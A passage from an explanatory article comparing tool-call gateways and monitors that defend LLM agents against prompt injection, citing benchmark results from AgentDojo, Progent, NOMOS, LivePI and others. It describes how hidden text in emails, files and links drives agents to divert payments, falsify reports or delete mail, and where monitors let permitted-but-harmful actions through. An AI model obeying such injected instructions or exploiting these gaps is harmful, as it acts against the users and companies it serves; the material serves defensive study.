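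A more specific rule could have caught it. For requests such as "delete the largest file", Palumbo and colleagues have the monitor work out from the file list which one is largest and block the deletion of any other. The accounts department could do something similar with its purchase orders. The gateway would allow a payment only if it matched an unpaid order with the same supplier for the same amount, and only once for each order. The 9,500 payment would then fail because nobody ordered anything, and the email can't change the purchase order records. But someone would have to enter every order in advance, and a person would still have to handle any bill that arrived without one.

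Somebody also has to translate such requirements into rules. Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate an airline's written policy into Datalog five times. Each version matched a reviewing model's judgment on every decision recorded during its development, but in new tests, agents' success rates ranged from 67% to 100% across the five versions. Seven of the eight failures were cancellations that the rules wrongly blocked, mainly because they required a reason from every customer when the policy required one only in certain cases.

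### What a gateway can apply by itself

A company with a working agent and a gateway would prefer not to rebuild the agent. Narisetty and colleagues judge that CaMeL requires rewriting the agent and that FIDES requires a new planner, the part of the agent program that decides what happens next. They judge that a company can add FORGE to an existing agent.

FORGE needs more than a gateway. It has to track what the model read before acting, so it inserts code around calls to both the model and the tools. A gateway in front of the tools handles only tool calls and their results. Narisetty and colleagues point out that such a layer can't observe how untrusted text turned into an argument inside the model. Progent, which can also run as a proxy in front of an unmodified agent, checks tool names and arguments but doesn't track where the arguments came from.

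| Method | What has to change | Can a gateway do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Taint label on the whole session | Nothing, if all outside text reaches the agent through the gateway | Yes |
| Comparison with a supplier register or purchase orders | Nothing in the agent, but the gateway needs the records | Yes |
| FORGE | Extra code around model calls and tool calls | No |
| FIDES | A new planner | No |
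| CaMeL | The whole agent, rebuilt around an interpreter | No |

A session label is easy to add. The gateway marks the session as tainted when `read_email` returns a message, and refuses consequential calls after that. A rule in AWS's Dogwood language, which can test whether an earlier call happened, could do this. The label would suit an agent that reads email only occasionally. The accounts agent reads email in order to pay, so it would be unable to pay as soon as it started work. For that agent, comparison with trusted records is better.

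### Harm that stays within the rules

Some attackers can do harm without a forbidden action. Suppose the employee asks the agent to send the finance director a summary of overdue invoices. In FIDES, the quarantined model writes the summary and the main model sends it without reading it. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that hidden text in one email can get the quarantined model to leave out an invoice or return an empty summary. The agent then makes only the tool calls the employee asked for, but the report is false. CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude this kind of harm from their goals. In FORGE's tests with the reminder, every attack that still worked got the agent to recommend the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which involves no tool call.

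The summary could also contain a link to a fake login page, which the finance director may well trust more from the company's own agent than from a stranger. A policy that requires only a trusted recipient would let the message through. In their tests, Costa and colleagues allowed Slack messages influenced by untrusted text only if they contained no web addresses. That rule stops the link, but a fraudster could supply a telephone number instead.

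Calls that are each permitted can also add up to something nobody would have permitted. Palumbo and colleagues found this problem with their rule for deleting the largest file. After the agent has deleted that file and read the list again, a different file is the largest, so the rule allows another deletion. They added a rule that refuses the call if any list the agent has read shows a different file as the largest. A daily cap similarly limits repeated payments. These remedies work only against sequences that someone has thought of.

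Information can leak through the agent's choices as well as through the data it sends. Suppose the agent has instructions to ask a supplier for more time whenever the company's bank balance falls below 50,000. The request contains no figures, but a supplier who knows about the instruction can infer that the balance is probably below that amount. FIDES doesn't prevent this. Costa and colleagues argue that full protection would mean barring the agent from almost any visible action after it had read a secret. Their guarantee also excludes leaks through the timing or size of messages. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two working leaks of this general kind in their own system, one of which relies on an error that the attacker triggers. The accounts department can probably tolerate an occasional leak about its balance, but repeated leaks could reveal a short secret such as a password.

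All of these systems depend on correct initial labels, and text that the user pastes into a request gets the user's label. An account number hidden in a pasted email would then count as one the user had supplied. Narisetty and colleagues report that the released version of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted, so a developer who forgets a label can cause the same problem. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but each forgotten label would then block legitimate work.

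Genuine invoices also remain difficult. Narisetty and colleagues regard tasks in which untrusted content has to drive an action as the deepest open problem for these defences. CaMeL can ask the employee to approve the payment, but a busy employee may approve it without checking. An invoice for a purchase can be checked against the purchase order, but a meeting request has no such record behind it. FIDES can create the calendar entry from details in the untrusted email if the company's policy allows it, which is reasonable because a false meeting does little harm. A company has to make this judgement separately for each tool, based on the worst thing an attacker could do by controlling the tool's arguments.

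### Giving up a capability

A company can avoid much of this by building an agent that can't do the harm in the first place. One option is to break up the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and external communication that Willison (2025) describes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from stolen data to harmful actions such as payments. As quoted in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the rule applies until research allows models to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. Until then, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any one session:

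- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

A payment changes state, so the accounts agent has all three. The company could stop the agent from reading email and have it pay only from purchase orders. Or it could let the agent prepare payments for an employee to release at the bank.

The usual objection is that useful agents need all three properties, and Meta's own example supports this. Email-Bot summarises new messages from any sender, searches the existing inbox and sends replies, and losing any one of these functions would make it much less useful. Bowley argues in *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* that people don't yet appreciate how far the trifecta restricts what agents can do. His examples of private data and untrusted input include invoices, customer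 emails and supplier documents, which make up most of what an accounts department handles.

The rule allows an exception. According to yeasy, in *7.6 Agents Rule of Two 与智能体安全设计原则*, an agent that needs all three properties should at least have supervision or reliable validation. Supervision by an employee who approves 60 payments each morning doesn't add much. Comparing each payment with its purchase order is probably more reliable.

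Applying the limit to each session separately also leaves a gap, because a false note in the agent's memory can carry an attack into a later session. If the note is stored without its untrusted label, a session that opens it but reads no email will appear to stay within the limit.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, by 11 authors from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft, recommends giving up some flexibility by constraining agents so that they can't solve arbitrary tasks (quoted in Willison, 2025). This could work fairly well for the accounts department. A model with no tools would read each email and fill in a form with the order number and the amount. An ordinary program would compare the form with the purchase orders, take the account number from the register and pay whatever matched. Employees would deal with the rest. An attacker who completely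 controlled the model could then do little more than bring forward a payment that the company had already agreed to make. Email-Bot has no equivalent of a purchase order, because nobody writes down in advance which replies it should send.

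## What the experiments have measured

If the argument for gateways is right, attackers will still persuade the model about as often, but the gateway will stop the resulting calls. Several research groups have tested this by running agents with different checks and counting how often the attacker achieved their goal. Most of the results below come from real language models, but some come from simulations, which depend on what the researchers assumed about models and people.

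### How AgentDojo works

Many of these tests run on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with four simulated environments for agents: an office workspace, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each environment has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment and hides the injection in something the agent will read. The bank's 16 user tasks and nine injection tasks give 144 test cases. The first version had 629 cases across the four environments, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports more than 900.

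After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated accounts to check whether the user's task was completed and whether the attacker's was. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't use a model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

In 2024 the more capable models were easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they followed the injected instructions. Developers have since trained their best models to resist injections, so this pattern may no longer hold for those models. A small model's low attack success rate can still reflect incompetence rather than resistance.

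### Checks inside and outside the model

In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) ran the same tests on both kinds of check. They wrote 13 tasks for an agent with 12 tools, seven of which can change something, for example by sending an email or adjusting industrial equipment. The agent ran on one of two downloadable models, Qwen2.5-1.5B or Qwen2.5-7B, both far smaller than the models behind most commercial agents. They tested each defence in 156 attack episodes per model.

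The experiments tested three checks inside or around the model: a warning in the prompt, spotlighting, and a detector, which was the same model instructed to classify text as hostile or harmless. They also tested four increasingly strict monitors outside the model, between the agent and its tools. The strictest allowed only the specific actions that the user's task needed and stopped confidential data from leaving.

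| Check | 1.5B: model requested the attacker's call | 1.5B: attack succeeded | 7B: model requested the attacker's call | 7B: attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% | 86% | 86% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| Warning and spotlighting | 47% | 42% | 42% | 40% |
| Spotlighting and detector | 12% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| List of allowed tools | 63% | 42% | 88% | 67% |
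| Basic argument checks | 67% | 10% | 81% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 67% | 9% | 81% | 22% |
| Strictest monitor | 64% | 1.3% | 84% | 7.7% |
| Strictest monitor, spotlighting and detector | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results for the strictest monitor fit the argument. Models behind it requested the call the attacker wanted about as often as unprotected models did, but few of those calls took effect.

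All 14 successful attacks against the monitor came from one task, in which the user wanted a report on a pressure reading and the injection told the agent to falsify it. The monitor let the agent write the report because the user had asked for one. If the researchers spread the episodes evenly over the tasks, each task had 12, and the larger model wrote the false report every time. More checks on arguments wouldn't have helped, because the falsehood was in the text of a file the agent was allowed to write.

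The test's design partly explains the low rates. The strictest monitor used the same list of authorised actions as the program that scored the attacks, so it could hardly miss an action that the program would count as unauthorised. A company writing its own rules has no definitive list like this to work from.

Aljumaily and colleagues' simulations assume that a persistent attacker wears down every guardrail until attacks always succeed. The researchers acknowledge that the detector's result on the larger model contradicts this assumption. They calculated the chance that an attacker using the best of the tested wordings would succeed within ten attempts. On the larger model, it was 85% against the warning, 60% against spotlighting and 0% against the detector. On the smaller model, the chance of beating the detector was 38%.

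On the larger model, the detector combination beat the strictest monitor without reducing the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. It could also stop the false report, because a detector looks for hostile instructions in what the agent reads, even if the resulting action would break no rule. But nobody had designed the attacks to fool it, and even 156 failed attacks are compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. The smaller model was a much worse detector, so a company would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

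### The quality of the rules

"A fixed rule outside the model" can describe good software or bad software. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 variants of attacks that would work against an unprotected agent, and ran each monitor's code on all of them:

| Monitor | What it checks | Variants it let through |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed tools | Whether the task may use this tool | 27 of 33 |
| Basic argument checks | Simple tests of addresses, file paths and values | 18 of 33 |
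| Hardened argument checks | The same, written to withstand disguised arguments | 6 of 33 |
| Strictest monitor | Whether the task needs this particular action, and whether confidential data would leave | 1 of 33 |

Many variants differ only in how the attacker writes a tool call's argument. An email may have a second recipient, or a file path may only appear to stay in a permitted folder. A careless check would miss these, just as a payment rule that read only the first payee would miss the second.

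The tests with real models didn't show this difference because the models didn't vary how they wrote the arguments. On the smaller model, basic checks let through 10% of attacks and hardened checks 9%. On the larger model, the rates were 21% and 22%. In a simulation where the attacker could try different forms over 25 attempts, the basic checks failed 85% of the time and the hardened ones 31%.

### Simulations of a fully compromised model

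Aljumaily and colleagues also replaced the language model with a program that obeys every injected instruction and tries every variant in the attack library. This is a literal version of premise 1 of the argument for gateways. They scored the worst action in each episode from 0 to 10 and counted scores of 8 or higher as severe.

| Defence | Attack succeeded | Severe action | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
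| None, or any guardrail | 100% | 100% | 10.0 |
| List of allowed tools | 92% | 62% | 7.1 |
| Hardened argument checks | 62% | 8% | 2.9 |
| Strictest monitor | 23% | 0% | 0.7 |
| Strictest monitor, with human review after untrusted content | 9% | 0% | 0.3 |
| Human review without a monitor | 100% | 100% | 10.0 |

The first row follows from the assumption that the model always obeys, so it isn't evidence about guardrails. The monitor rows are more informative because the monitors were working code.

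The finding of zero severe actions depends on the scale, which rates tools and ignores content. Writing a file scores 3, even if the file is a false pressure report. If an engineer relied on that report, the consequences could be far worse than those of many actions that score 8. The researchers say that an operator who takes this view should send such reports for human review.

#### Gaps in the policy

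The strictest monitor does this well only if its policy is complete. When the simulation kept each rule with a probability of 80%, average harm more than doubled, from 0.7 to 1.6. At 60% it was 3.2, and with no rules it was 10. Human review of actions that followed untrusted content halved the harm at 80%, to 0.8, but made no difference when there were no rules. These figures give a rough estimate of the harm when premise 4 fails, though the exact numbers depend on the 13 tasks.

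#### A cap on approval requests

The simulated reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests at first and fewer as requests accumulate. With no monitor behind the reviewer, a compromised model keeps submitting requests. Even a reviewer that did not tire let a severe action through in 93% of episodes.

A cap on approval requests per episode limits how often the attacker can try. Once an episode reaches the cap, software refuses all further requests. Severe actions fell to 17% of episodes with a cap of one, compared with 37% with a cap of two and 73% with a cap of four. The cap of one also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 99.5% to 95.4%.

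An accounts department couldn't use a cap that low if an employee had to approve 60 genuine payments each morning. It could set the cap just above the normal number or batch the payments into one request, but a fraudulent payment might go unnoticed in the batch.

The simulations also suggest which actions a person should review. Requiring approval for only the most dangerous actions added no protection to the strictest monitor, which had already blocked every harmful action of that kind. Reviewing ordinary-looking actions after the agent had read untrusted content reduced average harm from 0.69 to 0.26, but it required 0.57 approvals per ordinary task, which could easily cause approval fatigue. The reviewer's error rates are assumptions, so a real department might do better or worse.

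### Progent: rules written for each request

In the tests above, people wrote the rules. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a model write them for each request and uses fixed code to apply them. Each rule names a tool and its allowed arguments, and the code blocks any call that no rule permits.

Suppose the employee asks the accounts agent to pay this morning's invoices. The first policy might allow only `read_email`. Once the agent has read an invoice, the model proposes a new policy that also allows `pay_invoice` to ACCT-2260. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the two policies. A new policy that permits less than the old one takes effect at once, but one that permits more, as here, needs approval from outside the model. A person can decide, or the company can have the software accept or reject all such changes.

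An injection that fools the rule-writing model can't widen the policy unnoticed, provided that changes are actually reviewed before they are approved. If the software accepts every change, the solver's check has no effect. Only 6% of the policy updates in Shi and colleagues' AgentDojo tests needed approval. In those tests, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rates were 70.3% without it and 3.9% with it.

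Narisetty and colleagues retested Progent independently, using the small Qwen2.5-7B both to run the agent and to write the rules. They took the first eight user tasks from three AgentDojo environments and ran everything three times. They also tried the adaptive attack described earlier, in which the attacker tells the rule-writing model that a malicious call is a necessary step.

| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
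|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The workspace row provides no evidence about Progent's effect, because the undefended agent never carried out an injection there. Without that row, the averages are 38.7%, 6.4% and 4.0%, and the reduction under the standard attack is still about sixfold.

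A stronger adaptive attack might still work on gateways. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one template, and they suspect that its polite disguise also made the agent less likely to obey. Shi and colleagues had tried their own adaptive attacks with GPT-4o, and these succeeded between about 0.5% and 4.2% of the time, so the two teams' results agree. The retest by Narisetty and colleagues also isn't peer reviewed, and its researchers build security products on the same principle.

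Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, also retested Progent on the banking tasks, using gemma-4-26B, a larger open model, and found that it cut attack success from 46.5% to 5.6%. Of the 16 attacks that still worked, 12 involved two user tasks that asked the agent to pay a bill without giving the account number. Progent's rules came from the user's request, so they couldn't specify the payee and allowed the attacker's account number. "Pay this morning's invoices" has the same weakness. Yu and colleagues were comparing Progent with their own system and could run only Progent's automatic version, but their explanation of the failures doesn't depend on who ran the test.

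### NOMOS: rules compiled from a written policy

Yu and colleagues' system uses a model once to propose rules from the company's written policy, which doesn't change with each request. Ordinary software then rejects or repairs faulty rules, and the gateway applies the resulting set without using a model again.

Many proposed rules were faulty. The model turned a retailer's instruction to identify customers before doing anything else into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer. The rule also blocked the two tools for identifying customers, so no conversation could have got past it. Only ten of the 79 rules proposed for an airline passed the checks, and five of the 53 for the retailer. In a separate trial without any checks, eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five retail rules could never have worked. AWS's checks on rules drafted in plain language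 address a similar problem, and these figures suggest that such checks are necessary.

Yu and colleagues also tested the surviving rules on customer-service tasks with no attacker. The undefended agent broke the airline's policy in 66.3% of the calls that changed something, and the gateway reduced that to 2.6%. For the retailer, the rate fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The researchers counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, which doesn't cover every clause of either policy.

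For AgentDojo's bank, NOMOS produced three rules:

- Pay only people whom the user has named or who appear in the account's transaction history.
- Change a password only to one that the user supplied.
- Change nothing unless the user asked for a change.

The agent faced 432 pairs of user task and attack with the gateway in place. In 183 of them it requested a call that carried the attacker's account number or password, and the gateway refused every such call. The agent still followed injected instructions, much as Aljumaily and colleagues' models did. With a second agent model, Llama-3.3-70B, the attack success rate was also 0% under the same rules.

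That 0% leaves out some payments that the user never asked for. In eight of the 288 pairs under the standard attack, the injection demanded a payment and the agent sent it to somebody already in the transaction history. The same happened in seven of the 144 pairs under an adaptive attack, and in 11 of 140 with Llama. In one of the Llama runs, the user had only asked a question, and the agent paid $40,000 in four instalments. AgentDojo counts these as failed attacks because the attacker didn't receive the money.

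This is the same problem as the fraudulent payment of 9,500 to a listed supplier. The NOMOS rule that requires a request doesn't catch it, because the rule counts any payment to a known payee as requested. Yu and colleagues say that closing the gap would take a rule linking each payment to a request for that payment, but they haven't tested one. An accounts department could use its purchase orders to make that link.

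The researchers work for the company that built NOMOS and haven't released its code. They wrote the AgentDojo policies themselves because the benchmark has none. But they published every rule they enforced, so readers can at least check that no rule mentions a particular attack.

### LivePI: tests with live accounts

AgentDojo uses a simulated bank and inbox, but in *LivePI*, Zhao and colleagues attacked an OpenClaw agent that had live accounts. Overall attack success across the five models tested ranged from 10.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

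An attack's route to the agent mattered at least as much as the model. Group-chat messages always worked, emails worked between 2% and 20% of the time, and documents on the agent's own machine worked between 0% and 50% of the time. Links to hostile code repositories worked in all four attempts against four of the models and in two of four against Opus 4.6. Four attempts per model are too few for a reliable rate, but enough to show that this route is dangerous.

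Zhao and colleagues then added a filter for suspicious text and a set of fixed rules that could allow a tool call, block it or send it to a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex as the agent, attack success fell from 27.2% to 0%. On a separate set of 123 ordinary tasks, the rules sent eight of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one.

These are very good numbers, but the researchers wrote seven of the rules to protect what their attacks targeted, such as the cryptocurrency wallet, and they say the result doesn't show general protection. They also counted an attack as stopped if the gateway sent it to a person for review, so the 0% holds only if that person would refuse. The seven rules didn't cover many of the tools in the ordinary tasks, so a company with more to protect should expect more interruptions.

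### The cost in completed tasks

A gateway that refuses everything stops every attack, so its security score means little without the amount of work that still gets done. The table shows the share of tasks completed with no attack, except in the row marked otherwise:

| Check | Tasks | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest monitor (Aljumaily and colleagues) | 13 tasks, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50% | 71% |
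| Strictest monitor (Aljumaily and colleagues) | 13 tasks, Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 99% |
| Progent (Narisetty and colleagues) | Three AgentDojo environments, under attack | 45.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent (Yu and colleagues) | AgentDojo banking | 79.2% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS (Yu and colleagues) | AgentDojo travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| NOMOS (Yu and colleagues) | AgentDojo banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| NOMOS (Yu and colleagues) | AgentDojo workspace | 87.5% | 65.0% |
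| NOMOS (Yu and colleagues) | AgentDojo Slack | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| NOMOS (Yu and colleagues) | Airline customer service | 39.2% | 47.6% |

Developers of a defense tend to report smaller losses than outside testers do. According to Yu and colleagues, Progent's developers measured a three-point drop on AgentDojo, from 79.4% to 76.3%. The two retests showed drops of 17 and 18 points, though on different models and fewer tasks. CaMeL's developers also measured its seven-point loss themselves.

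Yu and colleagues convincingly explain why NOMOS's results vary so widely between environments. The gateway accepts people, addresses and links that the user named. Bank customers usually name the payee or pay someone they have paid before. Slack users ask for things like a summary of the article that Bob posted, and the agent learns the article's address only by reading Bob's message. An attacker's link reaches the agent in the same way, so the rule that blocks it also blocks the link to Bob's article.

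The accounts agent falls between these cases. Its regular suppliers are already in the payment history, but a new supplier's account number appears only on the invoice. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the NOMOS gateway blocked a legitimate bill for that reason, just as the Cedar policy's payee list blocked the stationery supplier.

A gateway can also help an agent finish its work. The smaller Qwen model often took unauthorised actions by mistake, even when nobody was attacking, and it completed more tasks when the monitor blocked them. The airline agent also did better when refusals made it try again. Its gain on single attempts could be chance, but Llama-3.3-70B's rise from 22.8% to 46.8% under the same rules is unlikely to be. The larger Qwen model completed 99% of its tasks with or without the monitor, and the benefit will probably shrink as models improve and make fewer mistakes.

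A buyer shouldn't be much reassured that the monitor had no downside for that model. Aljumaily and colleagues wrote both the tasks and the rules, so the rules fitted the work unusually well.

Besides reducing the number of tasks an agent completes, a defense can add computation and setup work. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, Progent made about 15 times as many model calls per task as the undefended agent, because a model wrote the rules and kept revising them. A NOMOS decision takes a few microseconds and needs no model, but somebody has to write the policy first.

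### What fixed attack sets can't show

Most of these results come from attacks that the researchers chose in advance. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that this is a poor way to judge a defence, because it is extremely easy to build one that stops a specific attack but fails against the next. They intended others to add adaptive attacks to their framework, AgentDojo, but researchers mostly quote scores against the attacks that came with it. Nasr and others confirmed the warning by breaking twelve defences, many with reported attack success rates near zero against fixed attacks.

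Small changes in the wording of an injected call can greatly affect how often a model obeys it. In a preliminary test, Aljumaily and colleagues gave the smaller Qwen model the same kind of injected call in six wordings. It obeyed one wording 50% of the time and another 4% of the time. A benchmark that included only the second would have made the model look nearly immune.

A benchmark can also miss harm that its designers didn't define as the attacker's goal. Besides the diverted payments, Yu and colleagues found nine workspace runs in which the gateway stopped the data theft but allowed deletions that the attacker had ordered. The agent deleted 37 of the user's emails, but AgentDojo recorded the attacks as failures because no data was stolen.

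The benchmark can also overcount successful attacks. In 11 Slack runs, the gateway refused every harmful call, but the benchmark counted the attacks as successful because its test for that goal checked what the agent had requested. Attack success rates for different defences are therefore not always comparable, even on the same benchmark.

AgentDojo lets an attacker change the text of existing records but not create new ones, so it can't test attacks in which a fraudster gets into the transaction history and becomes a known payee under NOMOS's rule. It also mainly covers injections in content that tools return. *ToolFence* (2026) had to combine four benchmarks to include poisoned tool descriptions, poisoned memory and attacks that develop over many steps.

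Researchers have begun to test gateways, usually their own designs, against attacks that adapt. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) reports that automated methods that repeatedly rewrite an attack rarely got past its defence against poisoned tool descriptions. The checks in that defence never read the descriptions, so rewording them could do little to influence the checks. The attacking model in the Kairos tests did somewhat better, with a success rate of 8.8%, against a system in which a second model makes some of the decisions. These results fit the idea that an attacker gains most from adapting when the check reads the attacker's text, but the systems and tests differ too much to prove it.

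Independent tests are scarcer. Narisetty and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that nobody had yet run a standard, independent test of these systems in which the attacker knows the policy. Their own retest used a weak model, while LivePI used much stronger models but a fixed set of attacks.

Testing with a weak model matters less for a gateway with fixed rules than for a detector, because a simulated model that requests every forbidden call tests those rules more harshly than any real model that sometimes refuses. But it may be a poor test of what a capable agent could do with permitted calls. Unlike a program that works through a list of 33 variants, a frontier model working for an attacker could study the gateway's refusals, work out what the rules allow and combine several permitted actions into something harmful.

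Narisetty and colleagues next want to test an attack that uses only actions the policy allows. The false pressure reports got through because the policy allowed them, and so did payments to known payees, even under the standard attack.
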